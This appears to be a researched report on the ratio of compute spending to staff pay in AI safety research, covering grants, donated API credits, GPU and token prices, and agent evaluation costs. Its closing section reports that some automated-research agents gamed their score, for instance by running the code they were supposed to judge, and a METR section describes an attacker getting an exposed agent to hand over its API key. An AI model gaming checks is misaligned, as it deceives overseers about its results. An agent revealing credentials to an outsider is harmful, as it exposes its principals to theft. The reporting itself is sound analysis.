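A few grants pay specifically for compute. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for a compute budget in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. That amount would pay for one nonprofit researcher for about 13 months. Three months later, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in general support, 38 times as much. The two grants don't show the ratio of compute to labour, because they may cover different periods and general support can also pay for compute. Epoch AI mainly studies trends in AI, so its needs may also differ from those of a group testing safety methods.

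*4 different projects*, a 2023 proposal on the funding site Manifund, gives a more direct estimate. In it, Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez requested compute funding for 11 full-time collaborators outside the company. They were studying flattery by language models, debate between models, the accuracy of written reasoning, and model organisms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was distributing money through the site, gave $200,000 and expected it to last about two months. That comes to about $9,100 per person per month, close to what Anthropic offered its first fellows in 2025.

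A lack of money seems to have constrained the projects. Aschenbrenner described them as severely short of API credits, and in October Perez reported about six weeks of funding left, with costs likely to rise. Manifund records a second payment of $200,000. By then, the first grant had helped two projects produce conference submissions. The $9,100 figure is rough because it is based on the grant's expected duration and the payments could also cover other expenses.

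Funders have also paid for shared hardware. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* reproduces the record of an Open Philanthropy grant of $1,443,540 over three years. The grant paid for a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab, with access for the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, both at the University of California, Berkeley. It comes to about $481,000 a year, including maintenance, which would rent 18 H100s continuously at today's $3.00 an hour. The same amount would pay for nearly five doctoral students at an assumed $100,000 a year each, so a lab with ten students using the cluster would have a compute-to-pay ratio of about 0.5.

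Other grants combine compute with other costs. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* describes a $660,000 grant for projects in the winter 2024–25 MATS cohort. Open Philanthropy lists two grants totalling $2,321,550 for the same cohort's research, and that total may include the $660,000. "Research expenses" could cover data, software and payments to human participants as well as compute, so dividing either sum by the number of fellows would overstate what each fellow spent on compute.

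The largest grant has the same problem. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is guaranteed and another $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for compute. The conditional part is nearly a third of the total, but it isn't a compute budget. If Resolution struggles to hire, it may also need less compute, since fewer people would run experiments.

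UK AISI has increased funding for its Alignment Project to £27 million and announced the first 60 grants. Amazon Web Services is one of the project's backers. If any of the support comes as cloud credits, not all of the £27 million is money for researchers.

### Donated credits and the theft at METR

METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it depends heavily on free compute from them, in the form of "significant free tokens" that it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

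A theft in March 2026 gave a rare indication of the sums involved. Over three weeks, an attacker used about $600,000 of credits that a model developer had given METR. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers had been running AI agents on a personal rented server, using a web app largely written by an AI. A fault silently disabled the app's Google login and left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found it and asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that lets software use a METR account. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information.

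That is $200,000 a week, enough to pay about 17 nonprofit researchers. Over a year, it would come to $10.4 million, more than METR's total expenses in 2024. METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner:

- Staff were used to large evaluations and to frequent errors about usage limits, many of them spurious.
- METR's internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had hit those limits.
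- METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so no bill arrived to set off an alarm, and it had no way to put a spending limit on that kind of key.

METR lists 25 people as technical staff, who would cost about $300,000 a week at the nonprofit rate. As an illustration, if METR's own use of free tokens matched the thief's $200,000 a week, its ratio of token value to pay would be about 0.7. The theft shows that use on this scale could go unnoticed, but this was partly due to poor monitoring, and METR doesn't publish its normal usage. It has since added spending alerts where it can and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

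Donated credits can also cost the giver less than the recipient would pay to replace them. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic's gross margin for 2025 was 40%, which means that serving its customers cost about 60% of what they paid. If the developer whose credits the thief used had the same margin, $600,000 of use cost it about $360,000, while METR would have had to pay $600,000 to replace the credits at list price. METR can't buy access to models that a company hasn't released yet, so it would still depend on the company for those even if a funder covered all its compute.

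Donated credits matter much less to some other organisations. MATS's *Financial Transparency* values a 2025 gift from Google at $100,000, about 0.5% of the $20.9 million in cash donations MATS lists for that year. A gift from Thinking Machines has no stated value. In March 2026, OpenAI gave MATS access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding agent, Codex, worth an estimated $120,000. Some of that access probably saves fellows programming time, so it partly substitutes for labour.

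### Why company accounts don't give the ratio for safety teams

AI companies spend much more on compute than on people. Epoch AI compiled figures for three of them, in millions of dollars:

| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for serving customers | Staff | Other | Research compute ÷ staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 (with other costs) | in staff figure | at least 1.4 |
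| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 | 3.0 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 | 2.5 |

Anthropic's $2.9 billion covers all spending other than compute, because Epoch AI couldn't separate staff from other costs. Staff cost less than that, so the true ratio of compute to staff costs is higher than 1.4. The figures come from press reports of projections made near the end of the year, and Epoch AI calls its estimates somewhat speculative. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, are more reliable because both had to publish detailed accounts when they went public.

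These ratios describe whole companies rather than their safety teams. Most research compute at such companies probably goes into developing new models, while safety researchers usually start from a model the company has already trained. The staff costs also cover every department, including sales and administration. A company could raise its overall ratio by doubling its largest training run, even if its safety team's compute stayed the same.

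Anthropic's ratio could be misleading when applied to a small team. Ten frontier-lab researchers cost about $14 million a year, so a ratio of 1.4 would give them nearly $20 million for compute. That would rent about 750 H100s all year at $3.00 an hour each, or pay for Gemma Scope's compute more than 180 times. Some safety teams may well use that much, particularly if they train large models with reinforcement learning, but company accounts are not evidence that they do.

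### Do safety projects spend too much on compute?

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation, worry that safety researchers spend too freely on compute. They point out that a $5,000 or $10,000 experiment can cost as much as a committed donor gives to charity in a year, and that some compute spending reaches a high annual salary within a month. Their main complaint is that organisations think carefully before creating a job, but a researcher may start an expensive experiment without anyone asking how the result would reduce the risk from AI.

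Others reply that the critics are looking at the wrong expense, because if a project is worth months of skilled people's time, another $10,000 for compute is unlikely to make it a bad use of money. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* goes further and encourages grantees to consider larger compute budgets as well as higher salaries. A shortage of compute can also waste labour, as it would have for Perez's team of 11 if its API credits had run out.

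The reply is convincing for most SAE and model organism projects. Ten thousand dollars covers two weeks of a fellow's time or four days of a nonprofit researcher's, so halving the compute bill would save little. The reply is much weaker for long agentic evaluations. Compute for the MLE-Bench project would cost $396,000, as much as 33 weeks of a nonprofit researcher's time, so dropping unnecessary repeats could save enough to extend someone's contract by months.

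A more fundamental objection is that donors should fund very few such experiments, because AI companies already run many and experiments on current models may not show how systems with much greater capabilities would behave. The ratio of compute to pay is not enough to resolve this objection. If the experiments have little value, more money is wasted on salaries than on compute.

Checking the plans for expensive experiments would address the complaint about scrutiny at a lower cost than cutting budgets. Suppose a nonprofit researcher spends two hours checking a plan, at a cost of $600. For a $50,000 evaluation, the check pays for itself if it saves at least 1.2% of the compute. For a $36 SAE, the check would cost about 17 times as much as the run.

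## How the ratio has changed since 2023

Four things can change the compute-to-labour ratio: the price of compute, the amount a project uses, the researchers' pay and the time they spend. In terms of growth:

**growth of ratio = growth of compute price + growth of compute used − growth of pay − growth of person-time**

Adding and subtracting works for changes of a few percent, or for logarithmic growth rates of any size. For larger changes, it is easier to multiply and divide. Suppose the price of compute halves, a project uses four times as much compute, pay rises by half, and person-time stays the same. The ratio is then multiplied by 0.5 × 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3.

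Compute prices and researcher pay since 2023 are fairly well documented. Few safety groups report how much compute and staff time their projects use, so figures for both have to come from examples.

### GPU prices, token prices and pay

The cost of renting an H100 fell for about two years and then began to rise. SemiAnalysis's composite index fell 58%, from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. One-year contracts started much lower and fell less. The midpoint of their price range fell from about $2.98 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. The index gives more weight to the largest clouds, which tend to charge more, so it probably overstates the saving for a group that always shopped around.

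H100 rents stopped falling, although most of the market had expected them to keep dropping as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes this to fast-growing demand from coding agents and open-weight models, and to a jump in memory prices that made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. In October 2026, the cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

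Switching to newer chips saves little. According to 정's figures, a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September, about twice the H100's $3.28. The B200's peak speed at 16-bit precision is roughly 2.3 times the H100's, so each operation cost only about 10% less.

Token prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen sharply. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports a more than tenfold drop between April 2023 and March 2025. EconoTimes' *Epoch AI Data Show a 99.5% Drop in Prices* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data for models that score at least 86 on MMLU and finds a 200-fold drop over almost the same period. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but adds that much of the progress in AI has come from models that cost more to run.

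The best models have not become cheaper per token since November 2023. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, and $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo that November. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50.

The longest pay comparison starts with an early METR advert for a research scientist, with a salary range of $158,000 to $365,000. The advert is undated, but in it METR calls Anthropic's September 2023 safety policy "recent" and says that OpenAI has promised one. OpenAI published its policy in December 2023, so the advert probably dates from around then. By March 2026, the midpoint of METR's range for technical staff was 51% higher, a rise of about 20% a year. The bottom of the range was 81% higher and the top 38% higher. The job titles differ, so part of the rise may reflect a change in whom METR wanted to hire.

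| Price or pay | Late 2023 | 2026 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hour, composite index | $6.62 | $2.80 | 0.42 |
| H100-hour, one-year contract | $2.98 | $2.35 | 0.79 |
| Best OpenAI model, million input tokens | $10 | $10 | 1.0 |
| Best OpenAI model, million output tokens | $30 | $50 | 1.7 |
| METR base pay, midpoint | $261,500 | $394,000 | 1.5 |

If a project that rents GPUs, such as training SAEs or fine-tuning model organisms, uses the same GPU-hours and staff time as in 2023, these figures imply that its ratio has fallen by 47% at contract prices and 72% by the composite index. Nearly all of the fall happened before October 2025. Over the next five months, contract prices rose by 38% and pay by perhaps 8%, which would have raised the ratio by about 28%.

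### The same task at the same standard

The ratio can fall much faster for work that is billed by the token. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

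The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. The decline starts at 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because AI companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The average of 13-fold a year therefore understates the decline for tasks that only the newest models can do and overstates it for tasks that models have done easily for years.

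The agentic evaluation of 500 software tasks in the previous section used $80,000 of compute and had a ratio of 0.19 at the nonprofit rate. The team could repeat it a year later and accept the same level of performance. If the compute price falls 13-fold and pay rises by 20%, compute costs about $6,200 and the ratio is 0.012. If the team also needs only half the staff time because it has already built everything, the ratio is 0.024. If the price falls only 4.7-fold and the team saves no staff time, the ratio is 0.033.

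The cost of real agent evaluations has fallen more slowly than that 13-fold average. From o1 to the agents of 2026, the cost per paper of running PaperBench fell only 5- to 10-fold, because grading costs fell by only a little over a third.

A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article made the related objection that finished work also requires retries, scaffolding, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the price of these to fall much more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the decline may be a subsidy from investors. The first objection matters more for the ratio, because if tokens become almost free while someone still has to read the transcripts, labour will be almost the whole cost.

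Safety researchers benefit most from the price decline on tasks that an ordinary model can do well enough, such as labelling SAE features or writing training data for model organisms. They can move these tasks to a cheaper model every few months and save money even if the results don't improve.

### Testing the newest models

An evaluator who tests the newest models can't switch to cheaper ones, and the tasks have to be harder than before, or every model will pass them.

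HELM, a suite of 42 test scenarios from Stanford University, shows what broad testing cost before agents. Hugging Face reports that in 2022 running it took $85 to $10,926 in API fees per model, or 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours for models with downloadable weights. The total for 30 models was roughly $100,000, an average of $3,300 each. Three years later, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $4,400 per model, only a third more.

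However, the two costs cover very different work. HELM's $3,300 covered 42 scenarios, at about $80 each, while the leaderboard cost nearly $500 for each combination of model and benchmark. HELM's questions each needed one short answer, rather than the many steps an agent takes. The extremes of HELM's range are also a poor guide to testing costs in general. The $85 model was built for writing code and may not have been run on every test, and the $10,926 model was simply expensive.

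Static tests could also become expensive when repeated. The Pythia project released 2,464 checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training), and Hugging Face cites a warning that testing checkpoints can cost more than training the models.

In a hypothetical example of how the four terms combine, a team gives GPT-4 Turbo 500 tasks of 10 steps each in late 2023, with one attempt per task. In late 2026, it gives GPT-6 Astra 100 tasks of 100 steps each, with eight attempts per task. The instructions take 5,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000, half of which the model writes. The team pays the full input price in 2023 and a tenth of that price for cached text in 2026. An attempt costs $1.70 in 2023 and about $17 in 2026.

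| Term | Late 2023 | Late 2026 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used, at 2023 prices | $850 | $85,600 | 101 |
| Price level | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| **Compute cost** | **$850** | **$13,800** | **16** |
| Cost of a person-week | $8,000 | $12,000 | 1.5 |
| Person-weeks | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| **Compute-to-labour ratio** | **0.009** | **0.048** | **5.4** |

The ratio rises more than fivefold, even though the newer tasks take twice as much staff time to build and check. Caching accounts for the whole fall in the price level, because Astra's list prices are no lower than GPT-4 Turbo's. Without caching, the 2026 ratio would be 0.30. Running the old suite of 500 short tasks once with Astra would cost about $420, half of what it cost in 2023. The rise in the ratio therefore comes from longer tasks and more repeats.

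Actual budgets suggest a smaller change. Ethan Perez's collaborators each had about $9,100 a month for compute in 2023, and Anthropic's fellows each had $15,000 in 2026. That is 65% more, while METR's pay rose 51%, so the ratio of compute to pay would have risen by about 10%. The two groups worked under different terms, though, and the fellows' figure is a maximum.

Whole-company spending has grown far faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The quarterly figure is almost six times the company's personnel spending, compared with at least 2.3 times in 2025. Both ratios include the cost of serving customers, so they are a poor guide to the ratio for safety teams.

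### Are agents getting more expensive per hour of work?

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled every few months, but people who have studied METR's data disagree about whether the cost of having a model do an hour's worth of human work has also risen.

The argument that it has risen is based on a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different spending limits. Dividing the spending limit by the horizon gives an hourly cost. At their most efficient, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, well below the $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more on tasks near the longest they can do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour ones, while o3 cost $350 an hour for 1.5-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons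 also tended to have higher hourly costs. If this trend continued, a model might be able to do week-long tasks well before anyone could afford to use it for them.

This correlation was weak and was based on only a few models. The chart also used o1's prices, which were particularly high, for o3 and GPT-5. Removing those two models would leave little evidence of a trend.

The 2026 reply uses individual runs instead of spending limits. Among successful runs on tasks close to each model's time horizon, the median cost was about 3% of the human cost, and this share showed no upward trend as models improved. Counting only runs that cost less than 1/32 of the human price barely slowed the measured growth in time horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

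The two methods disagree mostly because a spending limit is much higher than typical spending. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. But on the chart, reaching a time horizon in that range takes a limit of more than $10, because the limit must also cover a few much longer tasks that raise the horizon when they succeed. Dividing such a limit by the horizon overstates the hourly cost of successful runs by 9 to 64 times.

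The 3% figure has two weaknesses. A model may succeed mainly on the tasks that are cheap. Also, METR's data gave only total tokens for most runs, so the cost estimates assume an even split between input and output. Agents usually read far more than they write, which would make the estimate too high, but it would be too low if the totals left out the history that agents resend.

The reply is more convincing for a company that wants to automate work, since it can set a low spending limit and give failed tasks to a person. An evaluator has to pay for the failures too. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task that would cost $240 in human time. A success costs $7.20, or 3% of the human price, but a failed run continues until it reaches a $100 limit. The average attempt then costs $54, or 22%. This estimate may be too high for newer models. In METR's data, including failures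 clearly raised the median for OpenAI's early reasoning models but hardly changed it for most others.

Neither hourly figure is a compute-to-labour ratio for a research project, because the human cost is what someone would charge to do the task, while the labour in the ratio is the time of the people who run the evaluation. Their cost per attempt can rise quickly even if it stays at 3% of the human cost. If time horizons double every three months, a two-hour horizon becomes 32 hours after a year, and 3% of the human cost rises 16-fold, from $7.20 to $115. The evaluators' pay might rise by a fifth over the same year.

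Both sides' figures imply higher API bills for evaluators who keep testing at the limit of what models can do. People who argue that hourly costs are rising also expect the compute safety evaluators can usefully spend to grow faster than the number of staff they can hire. But they call their evidence weak and think costs may rise less for safety-related tests than for METR's tests of useful work, since a one-hour test for a dangerous skill doesn't get longer when models become able to work for a week.

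### When tokens replace researchers' time

The ratio treats compute and labour as separate inputs. This was reasonable in 2023, when researchers wrote most of their own code. A coding agent now does work that a person would otherwise have done, but its cost appears in the API bill.

Suppose a nonprofit project uses $20,000 of compute and 12 person-weeks of labour at $12,000 each, so its ratio of compute to labour costs is 0.14. If the team spends another $10,000 on coding agents and finishes in eight person-weeks, the total cost falls from $164,000 to $126,000. The ratio rises to 0.31 if the agents count as compute, or 0.19 if they count as labour, even though the experiments are the same. It would be clearest to list experiment compute, research agents and staff pay separately.

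How much staff time agents save is uncertain. METR cites self-reported productivity gains of about two times in its own research and about four times at Anthropic, and says both sources include strong caveats. Even if researchers produce more code, they may not finish projects proportionally faster.

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to compare agents and people by cost. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a human with the same money. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do, so an agent that never falls behind has no expenditure horizon.

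METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to 85.56 seconds in March 2026, and the models started from that record. Each had access to 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on tokens and GPU time. METR then retested the results, because training times vary from run to run and some apparent gains were luck.

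To estimate human effort, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on a combined improvement of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six known cases. METR's final figure was about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

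GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four ranged from $600 to $3,300. The two best models ended with gains of about 1.5% and 1%, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains. The dollar figures depend heavily on what human progress costs:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
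| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's $150 an hour is equivalent to a salary of $300,000, excluding overheads. At the nonprofit researcher's full cost of $300 an hour, 16 hours would cost $4,800, and the horizons would fall between the second and third rows.

METR left GPU costs out of the human estimate, but including them would change it little. The two contestants each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs and set 25 records between them. If those records were on average as large as the six they discussed, GPU costs would add about $170 to the $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

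These details also allow a rough comparison of the ratio of compute to labour for people and agents. If each of the 25 records took 24 hours, the average for those six, the contestants' time was worth $90,000 at METR's rate and their ratio was 0.07 to 0.09. For the agents, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The rest went on tokens, and counting those as the agent's labour gives a ratio of 2.3 to 9. Part of this gap is due to METR's set-up, which gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs and probably encouraged wasteful experiments. But an agent's time is also much cheaper than a person's, so the same experiments make up a larger share of the total cost.

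Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported the cost of automated safety research in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in API calls and compute, or $22 per agent-hour.

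An hour of agent time cost less than a fifth as much as an hour of a fellow's time, but the two don't necessarily produce the same amount of work. In total, the agents cost about $18,000, as much as 3.6 weeks of a fellow's time or 0.6 weeks of a frontier-lab researcher's. The human attempt took two person-weeks, which would cost $10,000 at the fellow's rate or $60,000 at the frontier-lab rate, before compute. The agents scored far higher than the people but were not clearly cheaper.

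The agents' advantage may not extend to most safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single score for the agents to improve. On problems not used to develop it, the agents' best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues, the method tested had scored 0.78.

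The $18,000 also excludes the time people spent building the tests and checking for cheating. Some agents raised their score without solving the problem, for example by running the code they were supposed to judge, and the team had to detect and disqualify those results. If a fellow spent one hour on checks for every 20 agent-hours, that would add 40 hours, or $5,000. Four person-weeks spent building the test environment would add another $20,000 at the fellow's rate, which is more than the agents cost.
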